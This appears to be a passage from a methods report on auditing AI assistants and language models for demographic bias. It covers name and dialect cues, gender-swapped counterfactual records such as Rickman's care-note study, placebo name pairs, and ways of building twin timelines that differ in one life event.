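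The models' guesses also predicted their advice better than the cues did. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher for users it classified as Black than for those it classified as white, while the cue itself added only $238. But the guess came from a separate question, so it does not prove that the model was inferring race when it gave the advice.

A cue can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't identify the user's group. OLMo2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers to prompts in dialect and in standard English differed by 4% to 8%, the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Dialect slightly lowers a prompt's reading level, while past conversations raise it by about five school grades and make the prompt several times longer. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A user's old chats could therefore change a personal assistant's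 answers through their length or style, even if nothing in them reveals who she is.

### A second comparison

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, asked much the same question with more models and more groups. They used ten personas, each defined by a single gender, race or ethnicity, or age group. They signalled these personas with six cues, two versions each of a name, an explicit mention of the group, and a conversation history. The names and mentions appeared either in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, or in the user's message. The histories came either from real people or from a language model imitating them. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o mini, produced about 10.5 million responses.

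The team paired eight tasks with three attributes (gender, race and age) and counted how many of the 24 combinations produced significantly different answers between personas.

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit mention in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

With so many responses, even a small difference can be statistically significant. But the count shows how much the conclusion about bias depends on the cue. A researcher who put names in the system prompt would report that these models treat everyone nearly alike, while one who had users state their group would report bias almost everywhere. Real histories made a difference in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences between personas in only two of them. On two tasks, real histories tended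 to lead to higher scores for Black personas and lower scores for white personas, while explicit mentions did the reverse.

Two of the tasks have an answer key, which brings them closer to question answering over a timeline. In one, the model judges whether medical claims are true. In the other, it judges who was in the wrong in a dispute, and its answer is compared with an online forum's verdict. In some conditions, accuracy was more than five points lower for non-binary personas than for male ones. On the disputes, any cue lowered accuracy, by up to seven points. Fang and colleagues saw something similar when they put a profile of either kind into a model's memory, so a tester should also run each timeline with no cue to measure how much accuracy drops for both twins.

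The studies by Tonneau's and Weeber's teams share some questions, so they are not fully independent. Both found that explicit labels separate groups more than names do. Both also concluded that models do not connect names or chat histories to a group in the same way as labels, and that claims of bias should rest on more than one cue.

Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report 0.66, probably because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. A question about chest pain gets a yes under any cue and a question about a scratch gets a no, so the answers correlate highly even if the cues have unrelated effects. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, so their figure is the better guide to whether cues have the same effect.

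Neither team tested questions about a user's own records. A cue has less room to sway a lookup, such as Emily's start date, than advice about a salary. The risk seems higher when the reader has to interpret an entry or when the cue affects what the retriever finds.

### What else a name conveys

Names are the most common cue and the easiest to put on a timeline, but names differ in more than the group they suggest. Audit researchers have long recognised that a name can suggest social class as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models job, credit and medical cases that differed only in the applicant's name, and acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class. Likewise, if a system answers Emily's questions better than Lakisha's, the difference could be due to race, class or both.

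Names also suggest an age. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used for Black women includes Hattie, Lula and Minnie, and another includes Jamiya, Taniyah and Damiyah. Emily was born in 1994, so a twin called Hattie would have a name that fits her group but seems odd for her birth year.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to rank these influences in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave small open models sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" and asked which of two names fitted better. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect of the four attributes they measured, followed by age, popularity and race, but the order of the two names mattered more than any of these. The task is contrived, and the ranking is partly unfair because several of the sentences are about age. The results still show that a comparison of a common white name with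 a rare Black one may be measuring the effect of popularity.

Spelling matters separately from frequency. Language models split uncommon words into several tokens, so "Emily" might be one token and "Lakisha" three. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), an early study of this, sorted 5,748 first names by race, frequency and number of tokens to examine each separately. Bhetwal and colleagues found no large effect of the number of tokens on which name a model chose.

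A retriever may be more sensitive to spelling. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested ColBERTv2, a retriever that scores a document by finding the best match in it for each token of the query. The query might be "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the document a short professional profile in which only the name changes. In one set of trials, swapping names such as Emily and Lakisha changed the score by 11.4% on average. Replacing Emily with an invented string such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7%, and replacing one number word with another changed it by 1.5%.

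The name "Zephyrox" is not associated with any race, so a large change in score after a name swap does not prove that the retriever reacted to race, though it does not rule that out. The race and gender associated with a name predicted some of its effect on the score, as did its letters, but Kong could not separate the two because a name's spelling is correlated with race and gender. The experiment used a non-standard version of the retriever and did not test personal records.

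In a timeline, the effect of a name would depend on where it occurs. A retriever ranks one person's entries against each other, so a name that lowered every score equally would not change the ranking. But suppose the January visit reads "Emily sees the dentist" and the May one reads "Checkup, no cavities". Changing the name then changes only the first entry's score, which could determine which entry reaches the reader. Keyword search would avoid this for questions that don't include the name. In Kong's comparison of retrievers, BM25 was not sensitive to names because the swapped names never appeared in the queries.

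### Famous namesakes and swapped names

Language models associate some first names with a particular person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave early language models a first name and looked at the word they predicted next. After "Donald" alone, GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. After a sentence introducing Donald as the speaker's best friend, the probability was still 34.1%.

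They then tested whether this affects reading comprehension. They wrote 26 question-answering templates with slots for two people, filled the slots with two names of the same gender, and then swapped the names. The swap changed the answers of RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, in 15.7% of cases, and in 51.0% of cases on the five templates it affected most. The names that most often changed this model's answers when swapped included Meghan and Hillary, which suggests an effect of fame, but also Mark and Andrew. In another model, XLNet-large, Emily had the highest rate of changed answers, at 23.2%.

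The names in each of these pairs shared a gender, and the researchers did not choose them to differ by any other group, although they did not match them on race. An effect of changing the name is therefore not necessarily an effect of changing the group. If a tester compared Emily with Lakisha on XLNet-large and found a gap, the cause could be that this model handles the name "Emily" unusually, rather than race.

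The models in that experiment are obsolete, and training could already reduce the problem. RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 9.8% of cases after training on ordinary reading comprehension, but in only 2.5% after training on a puzzle set that uses many names generically. Shwartz and colleagues suspected that the puzzle set had led the model to treat names as interchangeable.

Newer tests give mixed results. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognising insincere politeness, renamed the characters consistently throughout 508 multiple-choice questions. It kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships, and removed questions that depended on a name. Four of the five models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points of accuracy on average. The fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, lost nothing overall. Some of the loss may have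 occurred because models recognised the original characters, which they could not do with invented people.

The effect is smaller in school mathematics. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) varied the names and numbers in word problems, and new names lowered accuracy only slightly, while new numbers lowered it a lot. Emily's dentist question is more like these problems than like a scene full of veiled insults, because the name is irrelevant to the count. A modern reader that receives all three visits will probably count them correctly under any name. On the evidence so far, names have more effect on questions that call for judgment about people.

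### One odd name

A single name can produce what looks like a group effect. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked language models to rate patients' pain and decide on opioids, with race and sex either stated or cued by a name. In the first of their two studies, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Only two names represented white men, and almost all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. The other groups' pain ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

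Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit used many names to signal each group. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, nobody could have separated the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name.

Young and Matthews also extended the test to 17 models, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. A few did when they corrected within each model and setting. These all involved explicit labels and favoured Black patients. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rating for Black men was about 0.15 points higher with a label and 0.14 higher with names, but only the labelled difference remained significant after correction. Variation among names can hide a difference that a fixed label reveals.

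### Choosing cues for a timeline

A tester should therefore use more than one kind of cue and report each result separately. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of one pooled figure, since averaging gaps of +3 and −3 points would hide both. For a personal assistant, names and past conversations deserve the most weight because real records contain them. Weeber and colleagues regard real conversation histories as the most natural cue. An explicit label is less typical of what users write, but it is a strong signal, so if it produces no gap, the tester can rule out a faint signal as the reason.

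Each group also needs many names. Published tests range from two names per group in Young and Matthews's first study to 40 in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which examines summaries of résumés. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of automated decisions, uses five names per group and repeats the analysis with each name left out in turn, which would have revealed the effect of the name Greg Baker. It also reuses surnames for men and women of one race, so that only the first name differs where possible. A program that generates lives can easily draw a new name for every pair. It should draw names that suit the person's birth year and match the two groups on popularity as closely as the available names allow.

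Matching will never be complete, so the tester also needs placebo pairs, which put two names from the same group, such as Emily and Claire, on otherwise identical timelines. A difference between them cannot come from race. If accuracy is six points higher for Emily than for Lakisha but also five points higher for Emily than for Claire, most of the first gap probably comes from the name Emily. The tester should build such pairs among Black names too, because less common names may vary more in their effects.

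Vohra and Ravikiran included a placebo arm. In their main ranking test, a model ranked four applications of varying quality, each under a name from a different racial group. In the placebo arm, all four names came from the same group, and the researchers assigned them to pretend groups. Any difference between the pretend groups is a false alarm, so the arm measures how often the design produces one.

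Their study also gives a reason to test the twins separately. When the models saw one application under four different names side by side, they ranked all four equal every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when these differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings need not reflect caution about race. Still, a model that sees Emily's and Lakisha's timelines together can notice that they are copies, so each twin should have her own session and memory store.

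Finally, the tester should check what the system infers from the cue by giving it the finished timeline in a separate session and asking which group the person most likely belongs to. The placebo twins need the same check. Vohra and Ravikiran found no group difference that remained significant after correction, but they did not measure whether the models had picked up the race the names were meant to suggest, and they concede that small effects could be explained by the models perceiving race only weakly. If the system takes Lakisha for a Black woman in 30% of timelines and Claire in 2%, the name is a weak cue. If it also takes Emily for a Black woman in 30% of them, something else in the record is signalling race, and changing the name does little to change the group the system infers.

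## Building pairs that differ in demographic group

After choosing a cue, the tester makes the two timelines. A program that generates fictional lives can write both, but a real person's record already exists as text, so someone has to edit the cue without changing anything else.

### Twins from a generator

A generator like TimelineQA's stores each life as data before writing it out in sentences. The tester can therefore change the person's group before there is any text to edit:

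1. Generate one life and save it as data, including every person, date and place in it.
2. Copy the data. In the copy, change the group and the name or other cue that signals it, and nothing else.
3. Write out both copies with the same templates. TimelineQA picks its stock sentences at random, so the program has to record which one it used for each of Emily's dental visits and reuse it for her twin.
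4. Compare the two texts line by line with a program, and investigate every unexpected difference.
5. Compute the answer key for each copy separately.

Changing the group and rerunning the generator with the same random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, can give the twin an unrelated timeline. Such programs use random numbers in order, so if picking a man's name takes one more of them than picking a woman's, every later choice shifts. The five steps avoid this by producing an edited record, so they measure a direct effect.

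Suppose the tester wants to turn Emily into James, and the templates use the third person and mention her husband in describing the trip to Lisbon. Four of the ten entries might then read as follows.

| Date | Emily | James, Daniel kept | James, Daniel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Emily's birth | James's birth | James's birth |
| 2019 | Emily marries Daniel | James marries Daniel | James marries Danielle |
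| January 2022 | Emily sees her dentist | James sees his dentist | James sees his dentist |
| March 2022 | Emily visits Lisbon with her husband | James visits Lisbon with his husband | James visits Lisbon with his wife |

When James replaces Emily, the pronouns that refer to her change, and "daughter" and "sister" become "son" and "brother". Kinship terms that describe other people, such as "mother", stay the same. If Daniel stays in the timeline, "her husband Daniel" therefore becomes "his husband Daniel". A program that swapped every gendered word would incorrectly write "his wife Daniel".

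Published instructions for swapping gender often ignore this. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical advice, has a language model replace "mother" and "wife" with "father" and "husband". *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) has similar rules for medical exam questions, including one that changes "woman" to "man". Applied literally, that rule would change a question about a 26-year-old woman who has just given birth into one about a man who has just given birth.

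Emily's husband, Daniel, is harder to handle. If he stays, James is in a same-sex marriage, so the twins differ in sexual orientation as well as gender. If he becomes Danielle, the marriage is still between a man and a woman, but the tester has changed a second person and every entry that mentions her. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, swapped the gender of every character in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*, which keeps all the couples heterosexual. Doing the same to a timeline would also change Emily's mother, boss and friends, and therefore many entries that have nothing to do with her own gender.

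For a test of how well a system serves women and men, the better default when Emily becomes James is to change her husband Daniel to Danielle and leave everyone else the same. Most married men have wives, and keeping Daniel would compare mostly straight women with gay men. The drawbacks are that the change in the spouse's name can also affect the answers, and that the test leaves out same-sex couples. A tester with enough resources should build all four combinations. Suppose accuracy is 80% for Emily with Daniel, 79% for James with Danielle, 75% for James with Daniel and 76% for Emily with Danielle. A tester who built only the first and third would report a five-point gap between women and men, although four of those points come from the system's lower accuracy on same-sex marriages.

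Changing race takes fewer edits than changing gender because, as Draelos points out, English does not build race into its words as it does gender. The tester can turn Emily into Lakisha by changing her name and perhaps a label. Age is much harder to change. If the tester moves Emily's birth from 1994 to 1964, she starts college at 48. Moving every other date back 30 years as well lets her start at 18, but it also changes the answer to every "when" question and moves her 2022 dentist appointments to 1992.

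### Real records stored as fields

The same procedure works on real records if they consist of separate fields. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,368 short case descriptions from visits to a Boston emergency department, using one template for age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medication. They made copies of 9,346 descriptions with the patient's gender switched, then asked five language models how urgently each patient needed care. Because the hospital data contain no names, Young and Matthews added invented ones and gave the patient in each copy a new name from the same racial group.

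The new name turned out to be a second difference, as with Daniel. Young and Matthews reran two of the models, changing the gender but keeping the name, so that Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became Keisha, a 59-year-old man. For pairs that got different ratings, the table shows the ratio of cases where the woman got the less urgent rating to cases where the man did.

| Model | Gender and name changed | Only gender changed |
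|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 1.57 |

With DeepSeek, changing only the word for the patient's gender was enough to bias the ratings against women. With Gemini, the bias appeared only when the name changed too, but the two Gemini runs used different cloud services, which may have contributed. Changing only the gender word can also create an unlikely patient, such as a man called Keisha. A timeline can better separate the effects of name and gender by giving both twins a name that suits either gender, such as Taylor, and stating each twin's gender explicitly.

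### Rickman's care records

Most records of real lives contain prose. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made gender-swapped pairs from the notes of social workers in England. Local authorities there have begun using language models to summarise such notes, and Rickman wanted to know whether the summaries would differ for a man and a woman with the same needs.

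The data covered 3,046 older people who received care from one London authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman took the social worker's description of the person's needs from each record and kept the 2,030 that had at least 200 words. Rickman then removed near-duplicates, texts over 500 words (which overloaded the hardware) and texts that would not describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy.

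Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then processed each remaining text twice. Its first task was to reproduce the text exactly, which it did apart from correcting spelling and punctuation. It then swapped the gender in this clean copy, so that "Mrs Smith" with "her one-bedroom flat" became "Mr Smith" with "his one-bedroom flat". Finally, a program counted the sentences in both versions and the words in each sentence, leaving out gendered words, and Rickman discarded every pair whose counts differed. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men.

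Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, each summarised both versions at six length settings. With 617 records, two genders, four models and six lengths, this makes 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The LSE press release *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports 29,616 pairs, which is double the correct number.

Rickman first compared the summaries with sentiment classifiers, programs that score how positive a text is. The 48 summaries of one record resemble each other, because some people's circumstances are simply bleaker than others', so it would be wrong to treat them as 48 independent observations. A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each record its own baseline:

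$$\text{sentiment}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{model}_j + \beta_2\,\text{male}_j + \beta_3\,(\text{model}_j \times \text{male}_j) + \beta_4\,\text{length}_j + u_{0i} + u_{1i}\,\text{model}_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The index i is the record and j is one of its summaries. The two u terms are the record's baseline, which may differ between summarising models, and ε is the residual. BART is the reference model, so β₂ is the difference that a male subject makes to BART's summaries, and β₃ is how much that difference changes for another model. With the classifier SiEBERT, β₂ was −0.009 and β₃ for Gemma was −0.033. Gemma's summaries of men therefore scored about 0.042 lower than its summaries of the same people as women, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

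Rickman's working paper *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (2025) checks how stable this is by resampling the data 1,000 times. SiEBERT's scores differed significantly by gender in all 1,000 samples for Gemma and in 40 for Llama 3, about as often as chance alone would produce.

On its face, the sentiment result favours women. Counting words relating to particular themes gives a less flattering explanation.

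| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's summaries of women were more positive partly because they left out more health problems. They contained about 4% fewer words about physical health and 8% fewer about mental health than its summaries of men. They were also vaguer. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary included a hospital stay with delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's had "subsequent health complications" instead. All three differences for Gemma in the table are statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's are.

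Gemma more likely omitted women's illnesses than invented illnesses for the men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis missing from the source. The pattern also reappeared in about 400 synthetic case notes. This is strong evidence about one small model from 2024, but Llama 3 behaved differently, so the result can't be generalized to other models, especially current ones.

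### Lives that don't survive the swap

Rickman went from 2,030 texts to 617, a loss of about 70%. Duplicates and hardware account for some of the losses, but removing texts about domestic violence and mastectomies changes what the test measures. It now covers only women whose records could equally well have been a man's, so a model that summarised mastectomies badly would pass. Rickman acknowledges this, and calls the treatment of such cases an important policy question that the method cannot answer.

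The check on word counts may have had a similar effect, since a text with many references to gender gives the rewriting model more chances to make a mistake. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits before they drew the sample for *EQUITRIAGE*, so the 22 cases left without a twin are only part of the loss.

Long timelines make the problem worse. If one entry in 10,000, at random, can't be kept when the demographic group is swapped, only 22% of TimelineQA's sparse lives, with around 15,000 entries each, would contain no such entries. A tester who discards whole lives would lose nearly four-fifths of the sample and keep the least eventful lives. A better option is to remove only the affected entries from both twins and report how many were removed. The tester can then test questions about pregnancy or breast cancer separately, by comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on equally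 hard questions about other events.

The tester can instead leave such entries in. Draelos did so, and the new *Gatsby* contains the sentence "The next April David had his little boy". Readers of a novel can get used to this, but a question-answering system might treat it as an error in the record. The tester would then be measuring how the system handles implausible entries about men.

### When the rewriting model changes too much

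Language models often make edits that nobody asked for, and these can create a false effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE*, using reward models, which score the quality of a text. They chose a feature that should be irrelevant, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote those reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A tester who compared the original with the rewrite would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalized opening vowels.

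The researchers correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that started with a vowel, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. The score difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct. Across the experiment, this method's estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added.

Rickman's cleaning step serves the same purpose, because it removes typos from both versions. But the swapped text went through Llama 3 one more time than the other version, so any changes from the second pass appear in only one of them. A tester could fix this by having the model swap James's record back into Emily's and comparing those two versions.

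The remedy works only if the rewriting model's stray edits are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature under study. The first condition may not hold for gender. When Draelos asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to swap only the gendered words at the start of *The Great Gatsby*, it changed the sex of a dog but left the Finnish woman who makes the narrator's bed and cooks his breakfast female. This is only one example, but a model that fails to turn a female housekeeper into a man may still turn a male one into a woman, and then the errors don't cancel.

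A rewrite can also make a question's answer key wrong. If the second rewrite drops Emily's May visit to the dentist, her record shows two visits, but the key still lists three. A system that correctly answers two would be marked wrong, which would lower its score on her side of the pair.

Word counts can reveal a missing visit, but not one word replaced by another. Rickman reports that the words on the theme lists occurred equally often in both versions, which rules out the most damaging replacements there. Asking another language model to check the rewrite is risky too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether model judges would notice an altered qualifier, such as "often" turned into "always". The four judges wrongly approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. A checklist helped a lot,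 but one judge still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. An ordinary program that compares the two versions line by line would flag every altered passage.

### Templates, word lists and free rewriting

The ways of making a twin trade control against natural prose.

| Method | What it can change | How the text reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Only the chosen fields | Bare and repetitive | Exaggerated reactions to the changed field |
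| Word list | Only listed words | Like the original | Gendered details missing from the list |
| Free rewriting by a model | Anything | Fluent | Stray or stereotyped edits |

Templates give the most control. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used case descriptions that clinicians had written for the purpose, with placeholders for pronouns and words for sex, so a program could produce male, female and neutral versions. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) changed one variable at a time in 1,001 intensive-care notes and ran a standard comparison program to confirm that nothing else had changed. They then checked the notes by hand and found that replacing demographic details from the hospital's structured data had caused no errors, but that about 5% of the vital signs a language model had extracted from the prose were wrong.

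They also tested eight models on the full notes and on less realistic template versions that contained only the variables of interest. Changing a vital sign flipped 4.4% of the models' mortality predictions with the full notes and 21.9% with the templates. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on each number in the templates because they had little other information. These figures concern heart rates and temperatures, so they may not apply to gender. But they suggest that a gap found on a bare ten-line timeline could shrink in a record with thousands of entries, and that a tester should repeat the test with the same episodes surrounded by different material.

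Word lists preserve most of the original prose because the program can't alter any word that isn't listed. Draelos uses more than 930 replacements. In *The Great Gatsby*, 42 of 3,407 sentences (about 1.2%) still needed correction by hand. The rate for *Pride and Prejudice* was only 0.2%, but the final check covered excerpts rather than the whole book. Some corrections were for words missing from the list, such as "perfume". Others were for details no list could foresee, such as shaving lather on a cheekbone, which Draelos moved to an ankle.

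A word list alone can't handle English pronouns, because "her" can become "him" or "his". Draelos therefore has a language model pick the right pronoun from the permitted ones, and a program puts it into the sentence. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a broader version of this method, in which a model picks the most natural replacement from a fixed list. For example, to make "the young researcher" old, it should choose "senior" over "geezer". The model picks a word that fits the grammar and tone but cannot rewrite anything else.

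Free rewriting is useful because references to a group can be indirect and spread over a long text. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) made this argument early on, and combined a model's rewrites with human ratings and automatic filters for large additions or deletions. That is workable for a few hundred short texts. For a personal record with thousands of entries, it is safer to use a word list and have a model choose among the permitted words. Free rewriting is best kept for the few entries that the list can't handle, with a person reading each one.

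### Measuring tools with a bias of their own

Rickman planned to use three sentiment classifiers. Before applying them to any summaries, Rickman ran them on the 617 source pairs, whose two versions differed only in gender. SiEBERT and Regard showed no significant difference in scores between the two versions. The third classifier, based on DistilBERT, scored the male versions lower by 0.0071 on average, and Rickman dropped it.

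That is large enough to matter, because the entire gap in Gemma's summaries was 0.0069 with Regard. The faulty classifier could have produced an apparent gap of about this size for a summariser that treated men and women identically, including Llama 3. The scores from the two sound classifiers had a correlation of only 0.09, and as summaries got longer, one classifier rated them more positive and the other more negative. The word counts are much better evidence of what Gemma did.

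Question answering doesn't need a sentiment classifier, because a program can compare a short answer such as "three" with the answer key, whoever the question is about. But many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers written in full sentences, and it could grade "James saw his dentist three times" more leniently than the same sentence about Emily. The tester can run Rickman's check on the grader, using answers that differ only in names and pronouns, or remove the names and pronouns before grading.

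### From summaries to answers

Rickman's method of making pairs can be used directly for question answering, but the results apply only in part. A summary has to leave things out, so no answer key can show which omissions are mistakes. A question about the date of a chest infection has one right answer, and a model given the full record might find it equally often for both versions of the record.

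Some evidence suggests that swapped pairs can differ in accuracy too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that twelve models showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups on FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 paired medical questions made from 801 case descriptions. However, those questions test medical judgment rather than the ability to look up a date.

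The findings on Gemma matter most for systems that condense episodes into notes before anyone asks a question, because writing such notes is summarising. The store might keep "delirium, a chest infection and Covid" for James but only "health complications" for Emily, and the system could not then answer a question about her chest infection. A tester can check for this by searching each twin's notes for the facts the questions require.

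## Building pairs that differ in one life event

A tester who changes one life event must decide which other entries to change with it, because many of the event's consequences are recorded elsewhere in the timeline. Emily's ten entries could all stay the same if her name were changed to Lakisha, but some would have to change if she had never finished college. Changing an event can also change the correct answers, which changing a name seldom does.

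### Emily leaves college early

If Emily's twin drops out in June 2016, when Emily graduates, no date in the record changes. Few people drop out that late, though, so suppose the twin leaves in March 2015. Her record then has no graduation entry. She still starts at the library in September 2016, so the gap before her job grows from 3 months to 18. The college reunion in July 2021 also becomes doubtful. Some colleges invite everyone who enrolled, but a reader model may take the entry for a mistake.

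| Question | Emily | Twin, reunion kept | Twin, reunion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did I start at the library? | September 2016 | September 2016 | September 2016 |
| How many times did I see the dentist in 2022? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How long was it between leaving college and starting the job? | 3 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Did I visit Lisbon before the reunion? | No | No | No valid answer |

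A program can compute both answer keys, but keeping the questions equally difficult is harder. The question about the gap contains the words "leaving college". If the twin's entry is "Leaves college without a degree" and Emily's is "Graduates from college", a retriever that matches words will find the twin's entry more easily. The tester can prevent this by changing Emily's entry to "Leaves college with a degree". The twin's calculation also crosses a year boundary, which makes it slightly harder however the entries are worded.

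Only one of Emily's ten entries is doubtful, but a full record would have 15 months of lectures, exams and student discounts between March 2015 and June 2016, most of which make no sense for someone who has left. Deleting them would give the twin a shorter record with an empty year, and replacing them with shifts at a café would make the twins differ in hundreds of entries.

### How people rewrite a story after one change

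Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with five-sentence stories in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. One crowd worker replaced the second sentence with one that contradicted it and made at least part of the ending no longer fit. Another then changed the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. For example, if Pierre dresses up for Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, he needs a brown sweater instead of his black cape. The team collected nearly 30,000 rewritten endings.

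The task depends on what Qin and colleagues call causal invariance. Some later events would happen with or without the change, and a good rewriter leaves them as they are. Emily's dental visits are invariant if her insurance doesn't depend on her degree, but her graduation is not.

Two of their published examples show how hard it is to edit minally. In one, Alec can no longer afford to buy blocks for his daughter, so he makes them himself. The rewriter also dropped the remark that she made words with the blocks "rather than structures", although the new version didn't require it. In the other, Ana decides against piercing her baby's ears. The rewriter replaced the diamond studs with diamond stickers, and Ana loves the fake earrings. A real mother who disliked the idea might well have bought no earrings. Someone told to change little will tend to find a reason to keep an event, and could similarly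 turn Emily's college reunion into a school reunion. The answer to the Lisbon question would stay the same, but the twin's life would be closer to Emily's than a real dropout's would probably be.

Early language models made larger mistakes, changing either too little of a story or too much. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a football match, apologises, and plays the best game of his life. The second sentence was then changed so that he learns the guitar instead. A version of GPT-2 trained on the human rewrites had him trip over the guitar during the song, apologise, and play the best song of his life. Without that training, the model sent him on tour with a band and kept nothing of the original ending. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) calls the trade-off between a natural story and minimal edits the task's major challenge. Models from 2026 write far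 more coherent prose, but the tester still has to decide how much of Emily's life should change.

### Three designs

A tester can respond to this trade-off in three ways.

| Design | What the tester does | Coherence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edit | Changes the graduation entry and nothing else | Poor if other entries depend on it | High, since one entry differs |
| Dependent edits | Also changes every entry that relies on the graduation | Good if the tester finds them all | Lower, since many entries differ and the tester chose which |
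| Insertion | Adds an event that no question touches | Good for minor events | High if the other twin gets a neutral event of the same length and date |

A single edit changes only one entry in the record, while dependent edits also change the entries that follow from it, so the result is closer to the record the person would have had if the event had gone differently. Dependent edits are better for testing how well a system serves people who dropped out, because those people's records lack lectures and graduations. They are also the easiest to get wrong. If a generator produces the timelines, the tester can list what must have happened before each type of episode, and can do so before seeing any results. A program can then find every affected entry, much as TimelineQA's program already checks that nobody bakes while travelling.

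Deleting a doubtful entry from both timelines often restores some control. If neither timeline has a reunion, the tester loses the Lisbon question but no longer has to decide whether dropouts attend reunions. Also running the single edit, which keeps the reunion, takes little extra work. If accuracy falls with the reunion and recovers without it, the errors probably came from the odd record rather than from the person having dropped out.

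Insertion suits events that change little else in the timeline, such as a minor conviction, a short illness or the loss of a second job. It can't represent dropping out, because that requires removing the graduation.

### Adding a conviction

Suppose the tester adds the entry "Emily goes to court and pleads guilty to theft" to the twin's timeline for February 2022. The court only fines her, so the rest of her year can stay the same. Six months in prison would have ruled out Lisbon and the dental visit in May. None of the four questions concerns the theft, and all four answers stay the same.

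However, the twin's record is now one entry longer, and this alone can cause an error. For example, a retriever might pass only the top four entries to the reader. When Emily asks how often she saw the dentist in 2022, the entry for her May dental visit ranks fourth because it reads only "Checkup, no cavities".

| Rank | Nothing added | Conviction added | Jury service added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January visit | January visit | January visit |
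| 2 | October visit | October visit | October visit |
| 3 | Lisbon trip | Conviction | Jury service |
| 4 | May checkup | Lisbon trip | Lisbon trip |
| 5 (not passed on) | Library job | May checkup | May checkup |

The conviction also happened in 2022 and describes Emily going somewhere, so it ranks third and pushes the May checkup off the list. The reader then counts two visits instead of three. A tester who compared this twin with the original Emily might blame the wrong answer on bias against people with criminal records, although the entry "Emily goes to court and serves on a jury" would have caused the same error.

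The other twin therefore needs a neutral event with the same date, a similar length and similar vocabulary. The two court entries above have nine words each. The retriever may still rank them differently, so the tester should log which entries it passes on for each twin.

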